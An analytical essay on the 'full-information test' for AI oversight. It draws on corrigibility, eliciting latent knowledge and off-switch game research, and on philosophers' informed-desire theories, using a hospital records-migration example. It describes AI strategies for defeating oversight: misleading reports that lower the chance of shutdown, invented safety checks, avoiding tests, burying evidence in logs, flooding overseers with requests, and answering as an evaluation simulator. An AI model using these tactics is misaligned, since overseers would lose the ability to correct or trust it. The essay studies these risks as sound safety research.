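# Which Facts Must an Informed Overseer of an AI Have?

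## What the full-information test asks of an overseer

An overseer of an AI system is the person or group entitled to approve its actions, correct it or shut it down, such as a hospital's head of IT or a developer's safety team. The verdict is the overseer's decision on what the AI proposes, for instance to let it continue or to halt it. Oversight protects people only if the verdict is the overseer's own, and an AI that writes reports, answers questions and chooses what to show can shape the verdict in many ways. The full-information test is one proposal for separating acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. An influence is legitimate under the test if the overseer would reach the same verdict knowing all the relevant facts. The main difficulty is deciding which facts are relevant.

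### Corrigibility and the ban on manipulation

The need for such a test comes out of work on corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and sets four minimum conditions. The AI must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". It must repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. Nayebi (2026) explains that corrigibility is appealing partly because designers need not specify all of human value, only build a system that stays open to correction if it goes astray.

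The condition on manipulation is there because an AI could better achieve most goals by breaking it. Soares and colleagues show this in a small model. The AI acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. If they don't press the button, the AI keeps maximising its ordinary utility function, which gives outcomes a numerical score. If they do, it gets a fixed score for shutting down.

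Suppose, for illustration, that the job is worth 100 to the AI, shutdown is worth 0, and its programmers are 50% likely to press the shutdown button if it behaves honestly. Honesty then has an expected value of 50. A reassuring but misleading report lowers the job's value to 90 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, for an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the AI sends the report. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 100, honesty yields 100 and the misleading report 91, so the incentive to mislead disappears. If they raise it to 200, the AI gains by provoking a press. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for manipulation do not fix this, because the AI still benefits from changing its programmers' beliefs and now has a reason to look for methods outside the penalty's definition of deception.

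Nobody had a definition of manipulation. The model treats actions as manipulative if they require some sacrifice from the AI and lower the chance that the button is pressed, but Soares and colleagues add that these features are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An AI might spend extra effort on making a new subagent corrigible, and that effort might help convince the programmers that the AI itself is safe. This is good conduct, even though it lowers the chance of a press. Pushing a verdict towards shutdown can also be fine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops an earlier requirement that an AI never cause a shutdown request, because encouraging one need not be undesirable when the AI's own actions would lead to catastrophe.

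So the effect on the verdict does not settle whether the influence was manipulative, and the usual next step is to look at how the influence worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which bypasses or diminishes a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes much the same distinction but acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

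Manipulation is hard to detect partly because a manipulator can use only true information. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire has no time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by putting a few flattering or unflattering photographs of one nephew on top, even though every photograph is genuine. A better valet would offer a representative cross-section. Better still, he would ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use and select photographs relevant to those. Armstrong doubts that any list of forbidden techniques could be complete, since a capable enough AI might lead a person to the same decision through an hour of pleasant conversation. The alternative is to compare the person's actual decision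 with an idealised version of it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to this in the comments, suggesting that one can instead ask what the AI is trying to achieve or how some idealised deliberative process would judge its actions. Another commenter replied with the example of an AI that is honest about its aims but has a skewed sense of which arguments matter. It lays out its case, answers every question truthfully, and still convinces the user of something wrong. Inspecting the AI's motives would not reveal the error, but comparing verdicts would, provided the neglected arguments count among the relevant facts.

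### Two verdicts

Christiano had defined corrigibility broadly in a 2017 essay, also titled *Corrigibility*. On his definition, a corrigible AI helps its users stay informed about its behaviour, correct their mistakes in building it and remain in effective control. A comment on the essay contains something close to the full-information test, describing an AI whose goal is to do what humans would want "if they knew everything relevant that I know". Such an AI gains nothing by deceiving people, because it goes by what they would have wanted had they known about the deception.

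Write V(F) for the verdict that an overseer would reach on a set of facts F, with the overseer's values and powers of reasoning held fixed. The influence passes if

V(facts the overseer has) = V(relevant facts).

The left side is an ordinary event in which the overseer says yes or no. The right side is hypothetical, which makes it hard to observe. More seriously, it has no value until someone specifies which facts go into the brackets. A relevance filter is any rule or procedure that selects, from all the facts, those the overseer must have. Each filter defines its own test, so the full-information test is a family of tests.

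A running case, the records example, shows how far the members of the family can differ. An AI is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records and asks its overseer for permission to finish. Finishing is worth +10 if the backup is sound and −50 if the backup is corrupt. The chance of corruption is 0.1, and halting is worth 0. The expected value of finishing is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4,

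so an overseer who goes by expected value lets the AI finish. The margin is not large. With a chance p of corruption, finishing is worth 10 − 60p, which reaches zero at p = 1/6. Anything that lifts the overseer's estimate from 0.1 to above about 0.17 turns a yes into a no.

There are several kinds of fact that someone might tell this overseer:

- Outcomes: whether the backup is in fact corrupt, and what would happen to patients if it were.
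- What halting would bring. The 0 is a summary, and behind it may lie a night in which doctors work from two half-complete systems.
- Other options, such as checking the backup before moving anything else.
- Colleagues' objections, say from a database administrator who thinks the move should wait.

Suppose the backup is corrupt and nobody, including the AI, knows it. The AI honestly reports the 0.1, and the overseer approves. Under a filter that admits every fact about outcomes, the informed overseer would halt, so the honest report fails the test. If the filter instead admits only what the AI knew, the informed overseer would still approve, and the report passes.

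Suppose the AI lies and says it has already checked the backup. The overseer approves, as the overseer would have done on the original 0.1. If the relevant facts are only those about the backup, its risks and its alternatives, the two verdicts may well match, and the lie passes the test. If the lie is itself a relevant fact, the verdicts probably differ, since few overseers would approve an AI that had just made up a safety check. The commenter under Christiano's essay takes the second view, calling it "clearly a relevant fact" that people generally would not want an AI to alter them if they knew it was happening. That seems right, but it follows from the filter that selects the relevant facts, not from the equation.

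### An older use of the same idea

Moral philosophers developed this kind of comparison long before anyone wanted to use it for AI. They were asking what makes something good for a person. Because people want some things out of ignorance, a line of theorists appealed to what the person would want if informed, rather than what the person actually wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this line from John Stuart Mill through Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton, among others. These theorists disagreed about how to qualify "informed".

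In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick first considers defining a person's good as what he would seek if he could foresee and fully imagine all the consequences of seeking it. He rejects this definition because some conduct changes what a person is inclined to want, and someone who has slid into the life of "a contented pig" may never regret it. His revised version asks what a person would desire now if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined "all the consequences of all the different lines of conduct open to him". This adds the alternatives and fixes the judgement at a moment before the chosen course can reshape the judge. Both changes apply to overseers. If an AI has changed what an overseer cares about since an approval, the overseer's lack of regret is weak evidence that the approval was right.

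Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, replaces Sidgwick's "all" with "relevant". For him, a rational plan of life is one the person would choose "with full awareness of the relevant facts" after careful thought about consequences. Yet a few pages later he describes it as the plan the person would adopt "if he possessed full information", as though the two phrases meant the same thing. According to Rawls, the principles of rational choice and the general conditions of human life together identify the relevant features of a person's situation. One of those principles favours a plan that achieves everything another plan would and more, and a second favours the plan more likely to succeed. Presumably, then, a fact is relevant if it bears on comparisons like these.

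Rawls also separates the objectively rational plan, which requires complete and accurate knowledge, from the subjectively rational one, which is the best a person can do with the information available. He accepts that a sensible person stops deliberating when a better plan is no longer worth the time and effort. An overseer with a half-finished migration on the screen can make only a subjectively rational plan, even if the full-information test requires an objectively rational one.

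Brandt restricted the information to facts that are both relevant and available. As Piper explains in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt treated a fact as relevant if it causally affects the person's desires.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an actual person A "full factual and nomological information" (nomological facts are facts about laws of nature) and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He calls the resulting person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual circumstances. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

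Framing the test in terms of advice exposes an ambiguity in V. Railton points out in a footnote that A+, who already has all the information, has no use for more but might still want A to seek some. The same can be true of the records overseer. An overseer who knew that the backup was sound would say "finish". But if asked what to want once ignorant again, the same overseer might well say "check the backup first". "The verdict of the informed overseer" could mean either answer, and the full-information test as usually stated does not specify which.

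### Too many facts, or a choice of facts

Giving the overseer every fact would avoid arguments over a filter, but the list of facts would keep growing until no overseer could take it in. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs how this happened in theories of well-being. The theory starts with full information about the thing desired and what follows from it. Critics reply that a person also needs to know about the alternatives, so its defenders add every life available to that person. Then they add the capacity to understand all this, and then the experience of having lived those lives, because a description of an experience is a poor substitute for it. In the hospital, the overseer would need to know the contents of every record, the condition of every disk and what each doctor will do tomorrow, and then all the same things for each other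 action the AI might have taken. Without a filter, V(relevant facts) is the verdict of an overseer who does not exist on facts nobody can assemble, so an AI could not pass the test and nobody could show that it had failed.

So there has to be a filter, and the choice of filter may decide the case. In the database administrator's case, suppose that hearing the objection would raise the overseer's estimated probability of corruption from 0.1 to 0.2. Finishing is then worth 8 − 10 = −2, and the overseer halts. The relevant-facts verdict is therefore "halt" if the filter keeps colleagues' opinions and "finish" if it drops them. Someone who picks the filter after looking at the case is picking the verdict, which is the valet's trick with the photographs applied to the choice of filter, and it is worse if the AI does this.

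A filter can still be fair even though it affects some verdicts, as any filter will. If people fix it in advance and apply it to all cases alike, it may give answers they did not foresee or want. A filter is a problem if people can apply it only by already knowing what the overseer ought to decide. Sobel reports that critics of the philosophical theories similarly suspect theorists of rigging the idealisation to produce answers they had already accepted.

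Armstrong raises the same worry in a form specific to AI in *The limits of corrigibility*. He argues that to know what the idealised outcome would be, the AI must do nearly all the work of establishing the overseer's true values, and at that point one may as well have it maximise those values directly. If Armstrong is right, the test loses the advantage that Nayebi claims for corrigibility, which is that designers do not have to specify human value. Sidgwick offers some hope, because he held that the ideal element in his definition is "entirely interpretable in terms of fact" and brings in no separate judgement of value. But his definition includes all the consequences of every open course of action, so he never had to choose among facts. An overseer does have to choose, and it remains to be seen whether anyone can state a rule for choosing that is short enough to use and does not depend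 on a prior view of the right verdict.

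## Telling the overseer everything the AI knows

If the brackets contained every fact, even an overseer with an enormous memory could not hold them all, because there are infinitely many, including whether each whole number is prime. Such facts can matter in practice, since the encryption on a hospital's backup may be safe only while nobody can factor a certain very large number. The complete list would also include the verdict the overseer is about to give. An overseer who reads "you will halt the job" on the list can hardly go on deliberating as usual, and a contrary one might approve the job and make the statement false.

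The most natural place to stop is at what the AI itself knows. This version of the test compares the overseer's actual verdict with

V(what the overseer knows + what the AI knows).

The overseer also keeps their own knowledge, because the AI may lack some of it. In the records example, this filter passes the honest report of 0.1 and blocks the lie about the safety check. The AI knows that it never ran the check, so the overseer is told this without anyone having to argue that it is relevant. Neither result requires a view about what is good for the hospital.

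### Seeing what the AI sees

Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the problem of getting the AI's knowledge across to the overseer. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an AI that produces an output and an overseer who scores it. The overseer wants the score to track the output's real value, so that an AI chasing a high score does good work. This can fail even if the overseer is smarter than the AI, because the AI may have thought of things while choosing the output that the overseer does not think of while scoring it.

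Suppose the output is a partly filled Sudoku grid, which is good only if it is part of a full solution. The AI solves the whole puzzle and shows a fragment. The overseer can also find solutions, but most of them don't match the fragment, so the overseer can't tell whether the fragment is good. Or suppose the output is a picture of a cat that must not contain a hidden message. A clean picture and one with a well-hidden message look alike, so the overseer has to score them equally.

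A comment under the Arbital page distinguishes these cases. The AI can justify its Sudoku fragment by revealing the rest of the solution, and the overseer can easily reward it for that. With the cat picture, someone could prove that there is a message, but there is no short proof that there isn't one. The records example is more like the picture, because one unreadable file proves that the backup is corrupt but no single file proves that it is sound. The overseer therefore most needs the AI to give the case against its own proposal, which an AI rewarded for getting approvals has little incentive to volunteer.

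Showing the overseer everything the AI sees is not enough. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and lidar feeds to a human (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Both have the same data, but the human can't interpret the cloud of lidar points, so the drone may have much better estimates of the shape and distance of whatever is in front of it. Likewise, a hospital overseer could have every disk log the AI has and learn nothing from the ten million lines. Arbital discusses showing the overseer the AI's thought process as well, which might work, but only if the overseer understands something about how the AI's mind is built.

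### What it takes to be better informed

Christiano's essay *Towards formalizing universality* is an attempt to define success. Its central notion is ascription universality, which an overseer has, roughly, if it is better informed than whatever system it has to oversee. To make this precise, Christiano needs a way to tell what the overseer believes, a way to tell what the AI believes, and a way to compare their beliefs.

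One can find out what the overseer knows by asking. The AI may not answer honestly, or may not be the kind of system that answers questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, someone could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Or someone could notice that a program outputs 1 when given the number 113327 and would have output 0 if that number were composite, and conclude that the program knows the number is prime. The main restriction is that the method must not itself work out the knowledge it ascribes to the AI. A method that forecast the weather and then credited the forecast to a thermostat would not count. Christiano concedes that "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition.

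For the comparison, it would be too much to ask that the overseer be closer to the truth on every question, because true information can mislead. Suppose the overseer runs a quick check that passes every sound backup but also passes 20% of corrupt ones, and the hospital's backup passes. The chance of corruption falls from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.02.

If the backup is in fact corrupt, the overseer now knows more and is further from the truth.

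Christiano therefore makes the comparison from the standpoint of a third party. Write 𝔼 for the third party's expectations, 𝔼₁ for the overseer's and 𝔼₂ for the AI's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the AI's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)].

In other words, the third party keeps trusting the overseer's estimates, whatever it learns about them and the AI's. For example, a hospital auditor might hear that the overseer puts the chance of corruption at 0.1 and that the AI's behaviour implies an estimate of 0.3. If the auditor stays at 0.1, then as far as the auditor can tell, the overseer has already taken account of whatever led the AI to 0.3. If the auditor moves towards 0.3, the AI seems to know something that the overseer doesn't. That knowledge could reverse the verdict here, since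 the overseer should approve only if the chance is below 1/6.

No single overseer can dominate every AI, because there is always a computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore proposes an overseer that grows with the system, ideally staying only slightly more powerful than it. This overseer could be a human judge who listens to a debate between AI systems, with longer debates when the overseen system is more complex. In a practical version, the debaters could also inspect the overseen system's internal workings and the examples it learned from.

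A trained AI gets much of its knowledge from a search through many possible programs for one that predicts well, and the winning program may not use human concepts. Christiano imagines a program that predicts by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, one could ascribe extensive beliefs about them to the program, but nothing in it is labeled with their names, so the overseer has to work out how to translate the simulation into facts about them. Christiano thinks none of the practical schemes in the essay would be universal without some further mechanism.

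Whether the overseer dominates also depends on the third party's standpoint. If the auditor knows a fact that the overseer lacks, the overseer fails to dominate from the auditor's standpoint, though it might succeed from someone else's. Christiano accepts that, on this definition, a company's engineers could be satisfied with an AI while its users, who have different beliefs, are not. So "everything the AI knows" requires judgements about what counts as knowing and whose beliefs to measure against, though not about what is valuable.

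### What complete sharing would achieve

If an overseer could be this well informed, the AI would lose one reason to resist oversight. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where a human and an AI assistant want exactly the same thing. Each observes something about the state of the world, and they must decide whether the AI takes a certain action. The AI can disable its off switch and act at once, shut itself down, or wait for the human to either let it act or switch it off. In the original off-switch game, the human knew everything the AI knew, and an AI that wanted to satisfy a rational human's preferences never had an incentive to avoid shutdown. Garber and colleagues drop the assumption about the human's knowledge.

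Their key definition concerns redundant observations. Let S be the state, O^H what the human observes and O^A what the AI observes. The AI's observations are redundant if

P(S | O^H, O^A) = P(S | O^H),

which means that, given what the human observes, the AI's observation reveals nothing more about the state. The human doesn't have to know everything, or even to see exactly what the AI sees. An AI that reads a smudged copy of the human's own report has redundant observations, even if the human can't tell where the smudges are.

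Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits for the human. This is because the human can use her own observation to make any choice at least as well as the AI could using its own. The same holds if the AI's observations are not redundant but it can send a message that conveys all of them. This is probably the best argument for using the AI's knowledge as the bound, since an overseer who has all of it can make the final decision without making the outcome worse.

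Without that knowledge there is a cost, as their File Deletion Game illustrates. A human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The AI doesn't. It has obtained a piece of code for the job and knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The human doesn't know that. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

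| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A human on version 1.0 faces an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Always waiting is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 on average.

Under the best policy, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human's decision only if the code is modern. A human whom the AI consults can therefore infer that the code is modern, and she again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four cases now yield +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 7/4. If the AI could tell her which code it had, it could wait every time, and she would run the code only when it matched her system. The average would then be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

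When the AI always waits but tells the human nothing, her verdict fails the full-information test in two of the four cases because it differs from her informed verdict. She refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. When the AI bypasses her for legacy code, the outcome differs from her informed verdict in only one case, legacy code on version 2.0. So an AI can respect the off switch perfectly and still leave the overseer with verdicts that fail the test, and bypassing her can bring the results closer to what she would have wanted. The AI therefore has a duty to inform its overseer that is separate from its duty to defer to her.

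### Informing the overseer a little more

If complete sharing is out of reach, one might hope that partial sharing would bring partial benefits, with the AI deferring a bit more for each fact the human gains. Garber and colleagues show that this isn't so. In a variant of their game, the human's system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is either type A, which suits 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which suits 1.1 and 2.0. All six combinations are equally likely:

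| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number. The AI's best policy is to wait, whatever the code is. If the digit is 1, agreeing would get the human an average of (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −3/4, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees and gets 3. The policy is worth (3 + 3)/6 = 1 on average.

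If the human can now see the whole version number and the AI still always waits, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, which raises the average payoff to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. The AI can raise it further, to 8/6, or 4/3, by running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B. Type A then brings +1, −2 and +3, while with type B the human refuses on 1.0 and collects +3 on each of the other versions. Her extra knowledge lets the pair act in every case except the one worth −5, but only if the AI stops consulting her about type A code. Giving her more information therefore increases the shared payoff but leads the AI to defer to her less.

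Messages can have the same effect. In games that Garber and colleagues construct, giving the AI one more message to send turns it from an AI that always waits into one that almost never does. The extra information never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games, but this guarantee fails if the human ignores what she could infer from the AI's decision to ask. More information can then make the outcome worse, and an AI could have an incentive to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people who can't coordinate in advance often reason roughly as this human does.

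The model is very simple, with a single round, free human feedback and payoffs that both players share, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples resemble common situations. Still, the examples refute the general claim that a better-informed overseer means a more deferential AI. The guarantee of deference holds when the human knows everything the AI knows, so a hospital that discloses only part of that information cannot assume the AI will defer more as a result.

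### Getting answers to plain questions

Perhaps the overseer doesn't need to absorb everything the AI knows, as long as the AI will answer questions about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) develop this approach in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, humans judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but their videos still look fine. The AI's prediction model must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that gets the model to report facts like these, which "would change our evaluation"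 of the outcome. That phrase already implies that a fact is relevant if knowing it would change the overseer's judgment.

A natural first method is to add a component, the reporter, that answers questions using the prediction model's internal computations, and to train it on cases where humans are sure of the answer. But two quite different reporters would answer all of these cases correctly. The direct translator reports what the model represents, put into human terms. The human simulator reports what a human would conclude from watching the video. They agree wherever the human would be right, which includes all the training cases, and disagree about well-hidden tampering. An overseer who relies on a human simulator gets only the conclusion she would have reached herself, though it appears to come from what the AI knows.

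An appendix to the report argues for "narrow elicitation", in which the AI would only have to answer questions that already mean something to the human and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what was going on. It would not have to teach anyone new concepts. Christiano and colleagues accept that important things may happen that humans have no way to ask about.

Christiano and colleagues care most about questions of causal history. If a video shows healthy people going about their lives, the ordinary explanation is that the people are healthy and the camera works. Sinister explanations are that the camera points at a moving picture, the people are actors, or tiny computers control their neurons. The AI has to reveal whether the ordinary explanation is true, but it doesn't have to explain the alternative. Suppose someone asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines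 in his brain tip him toward 7. They would accept "randomness" as an explanation, because humans expected nothing more. But if Bob names Paris as the capital of France and a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have remembered it, the answer "he learned it in school" is false. The hospital's overseer could likewise ask whether the status page shows green because the backup passed its checks, and the AI could answer without explaining how the file system works.

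Such plain facts might be enough if people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Christiano and colleagues think people can do this if AI systems keep them safe and leave them room to become wiser. A person today would judge only what happens over the next day or so, and choose whom to trust with later decisions, by default their own self tomorrow. That delegate would choose another, and so on, until the chain reached someone wise enough to assess the distant future. The proposal assumes that keeping people safe is relatively easy even while an AI pursues complex plans, and that people will accept AI systems that mostly wait for them to make up their minds. Christiano and colleagues also worry that the process of growing wiser could go wrong without appearing to, which they treat as a separate problem.

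By selecting facts, narrow elicitation greatly reduces what the overseer has to take in. To show that a training method fails, Christiano and colleagues require evidence that the AI hid something "that matters", and they decide what matters by informal judgement. This is reasonable for research on methods that fail in obvious ways. It also suits catastrophes, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone badly wrong. It helps less with a close decision like the hospital's, which involves no such catastrophe and depends on whether the chance of corruption is 0.1 or 0.2.

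### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even for plain questions, an overseer may not be able to train an AI to answer honestly by grading its answers. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this using causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how the variables in a situation, including an agent's decisions and rewards, depend on one another. They distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which report the value the agent considers most probable. For example, a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes may honestly disregard their reports and make a false call. When an agent is capable enough and has enough information, the honest answers are the truthful ones, so it makes sense to try to produce honest answers by rewarding true ones.

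This works only as far as the evaluator can recognise a true answer. Suppose engineers train an AI on small backups that they can check completely, and they never mark an answer wrongly. An AI that reports whether a backup is corrupt scores perfectly, but so does one that reports whether the engineers would think it is corrupt. The two AIs give different answers on a hospital-sized backup with faults too subtle for the engineers to notice, and nothing in the training record favours the honest one. Friedl and colleagues call the second AI the evaluation simulator, a general form of the human simulator.

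Their main theorem covers training in which the feedback is the evaluator's best guess and the evaluator makes no mistakes, but would make one in some situation outside training. If the training method doesn't favor some agents that perform optimally in training over others, it may produce the evaluation simulator. A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes during training. If an agent can learn the pattern of the mistakes, every fully capable agent becomes the evaluation simulator, because reproducing the evaluator's errors scores higher than telling the truth.

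The paper's title is broader than its main theorem, which rules out only a guarantee of honesty from feedback on behaviour alone. Such training may still produce an honest AI, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that it will. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that favour one kind of agent over another for reasons other than its answers, for instance by examining its internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods (techniques for reading an AI's internal representations) to provide feedback. Their setting is more favourable than reality in one respect, because they assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Nobody first has to find Alice, as they would in the atom-by-atom simulation.

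Under their definition of honesty, what the overseer learns also depends on the question. An AI that puts the chance of a corrupt backup at 0.1 honestly answers that the backup is sound. It would give the same answer at 0.4, when finishing the job is worth 10 − 60 × 0.4 = −14 and the overseer should halt. Friedl and colleagues note that questions about an agent's degree of confidence would need a different definition. The hospital's overseer would have to know to ask for the probability.

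### The price of the bound

The AI's knowledge is an attractive bound because one can state it without saying which outcomes are good or which verdict is right. An overseer and a critic who disagree about the hospital's priorities could still agree that the AI knew a certain disk was failing. They might disagree about whether the AI knew it, but that dispute would be about the AI. Using this bound therefore avoids Armstrong's objection that one must work out the overseer's true values before applying the test.

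The volume is a serious problem, though. If the hospital has 200,000 patients and the AI has read every record, an overseer who spent one minute on each would need more than 400 eight-hour working days and would learn almost nothing about the backup. Most of what an AI knows is irrelevant to any particular verdict, and this bound gives no way to pick out the relevant part.

A deeper problem is that the overseer may not understand the facts. The test gives the overseer more facts but no greater ability to reason about them. An overseer who can't interpret the drone's lidar data, or ten million lines of disk logs, reaches the same verdict after receiving them, so an AI that hid evidence of a failing disk in the logs would pass. To catch it, the informed overseer must also understand what the AI understands, which is why Christiano's overseers have to become more capable along with the systems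 they oversee. The test then compares a person with a much more capable version of that person, and their verdicts may differ because of the extra capability rather than because the AI withheld a fact.

The bound also leaves out whatever the AI doesn't know, including things it could easily have found out. An AI that wants to finish moving the records has a reason not to test the backup, since a bad result would lead the overseer to halt the job. If it never runs the test, it can truthfully report a 0.1 chance of corruption, hand over everything it knows and pass. The hospital could fix this by adding whatever the AI could have discovered with reasonable effort, but someone would then have to decide which facts were worth that effort.

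## Counting only facts that would change the verdict

The causal criterion is an obvious way to narrow down which of the AI's facts the overseer needs. It counts a fact as relevant if learning it would change the overseer's verdict. Hidden facts were picked out in roughly this way in the report on eliciting latent knowledge. For example, the overseer doesn't need to see 200,000 patient records if no record would change a yes to a no.

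Richard Brandt gave the criterion its best-known form in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counts information as relevant if being aware of it would change what a person wants or chooses. He combined this criterion with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett describes a person who repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The procedure excludes evaluative language, rewards, relaxation techniques and appeals to anyone's prestige. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would fade.

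This criterion is appealing because it needs no judgement of what ought to matter. Critics had accused Rawls of building a liberal democratic outlook into the conditions under which his imagined parties choose principles of justice, and Piper suggests in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt was trying to avoid the same charge. Which facts would move a given person is a question for psychology. A hospital could apply the criterion without first settling whether speed matters more than caution, because the overseer's own reactions would determine which facts count. The criterion also seems to lose nothing, since omitting a fact that would not change the verdict should do no harm.

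### An overseer whom nothing moves

Piper objects that Brandt's definition is circular, since information is relevant if it affects desires, and affects desires if it is relevant. That alone is not much of a fault, because any definition can be read in both directions. The definition causes more trouble when Brandt uses it to call a desire rational if it survives the relevant information. A desire is then rational if it survives all the information that would change it. Only desires that no available information would change can pass this test, and these include both desires that the evidence supports and desires held by people who don't respond to evidence.

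Piper's example is a drinker who wants alcoholic oblivion. He has read in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver and how it shortens life, but he is unmoved. The liver disease is therefore, by definition, irrelevant to whether his desire is rational, even if everyone else thinks it pertinent. Sennett adds the compulsive eater who knows the dangers and the alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends. Brandt had already accepted that some desires learned early in life may resist every attempt to extinguish them, and wrote that these "qualify as rational".

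Mill ranked pleasures by the preferences of people who had experienced both. Either their preference makes a pleasure the higher one, or their experience lets them recognise that it already is. Piper reads Mill as taking the second view and Brandt the first, and thinks Brandt was wrong to take it. The same choice arises for the full-information test. If the informed verdict makes an approval right, nobody can say that an informed overseer missed the point.

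A records overseer who approves every request would still approve after learning that a disk is failing or that the AI invented its safety check. Under the causal criterion, neither fact is relevant because neither changes the verdict, so the AI passes the test no matter what lies it told. The test gets easier as the overseer gets more careless, so an AI that wanted to pass would have reason to send so many trivial requests that people stop reading them.

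Part of this objection has a good answer, because the criterion concerns what *would* move a person, not what did. Brandt admitted that people cannot think about every feature of every option at once, and he quoted the psychologist R. N. Shepard's remark that deciders sometimes realise afterwards that they chose badly by their own standards. Piper concludes that, on Brandt's view, whatever failed to affect the choice at the time was not relevant at the time, but this doesn't seem to follow. Suppose a tired overseer skims past a disk warning on page 40 of a report, and would have halted the job if the warning had sunk in. The warning is relevant in Brandt's sense because a vivid awareness of it would have changed the verdict. So the criterion can be used to distinguish a tired overseer from an indifferent one, provided that "learning" a fact means more than seeing it.

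The best fix for the case of the truly indifferent overseer comes from one of Sennett's criticisms of Brandt. Brandt defines a rational desire as one that isn't irrational, so he has only two classes of desire. Sennett points out that there could be three: desires that information would weaken, desires that it would create or strengthen, and desires that it would not affect. The last would be neither rational nor irrational. By analogy, a verdict that no fact could change would neither pass nor fail the full-information test, and the hospital would need a different overseer.

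This removes the AI's incentive to encourage carelessness, but it also rules out some good overseers. Someone might refuse to let any AI switch off the hospital's audit log, whatever the AI said about the benefits. Facts would not change that refusal, just as they would not change the rubber stamp's approval. Treating the two differently requires saying which facts should have changed the person's mind, a judgement that Brandt's definition was supposed to avoid.

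### Facts that move people without being reasons

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), objects that Brandt's criterion counts too many facts as relevant. Someone who thinks vividly about digestion at dinner may lose all wish to eat. The thoughts are true and they change what the person wants, so they meet the criterion. But they are hardly a reason to skip dinner, and a diner who never thinks about them isn't making a mistake.

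Piper's related diagnosis is that Brandt confuses conditioning, which links thoughts to feelings, with deliberation, in which a person weighs considerations. His procedure may distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but that is not the same as distinguishing rational desires from irrational ones. Shemmer imagines a fully informed person who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. The convert thinks the uninformed self ought to convert too, but the uninformed self can reasonably decline.

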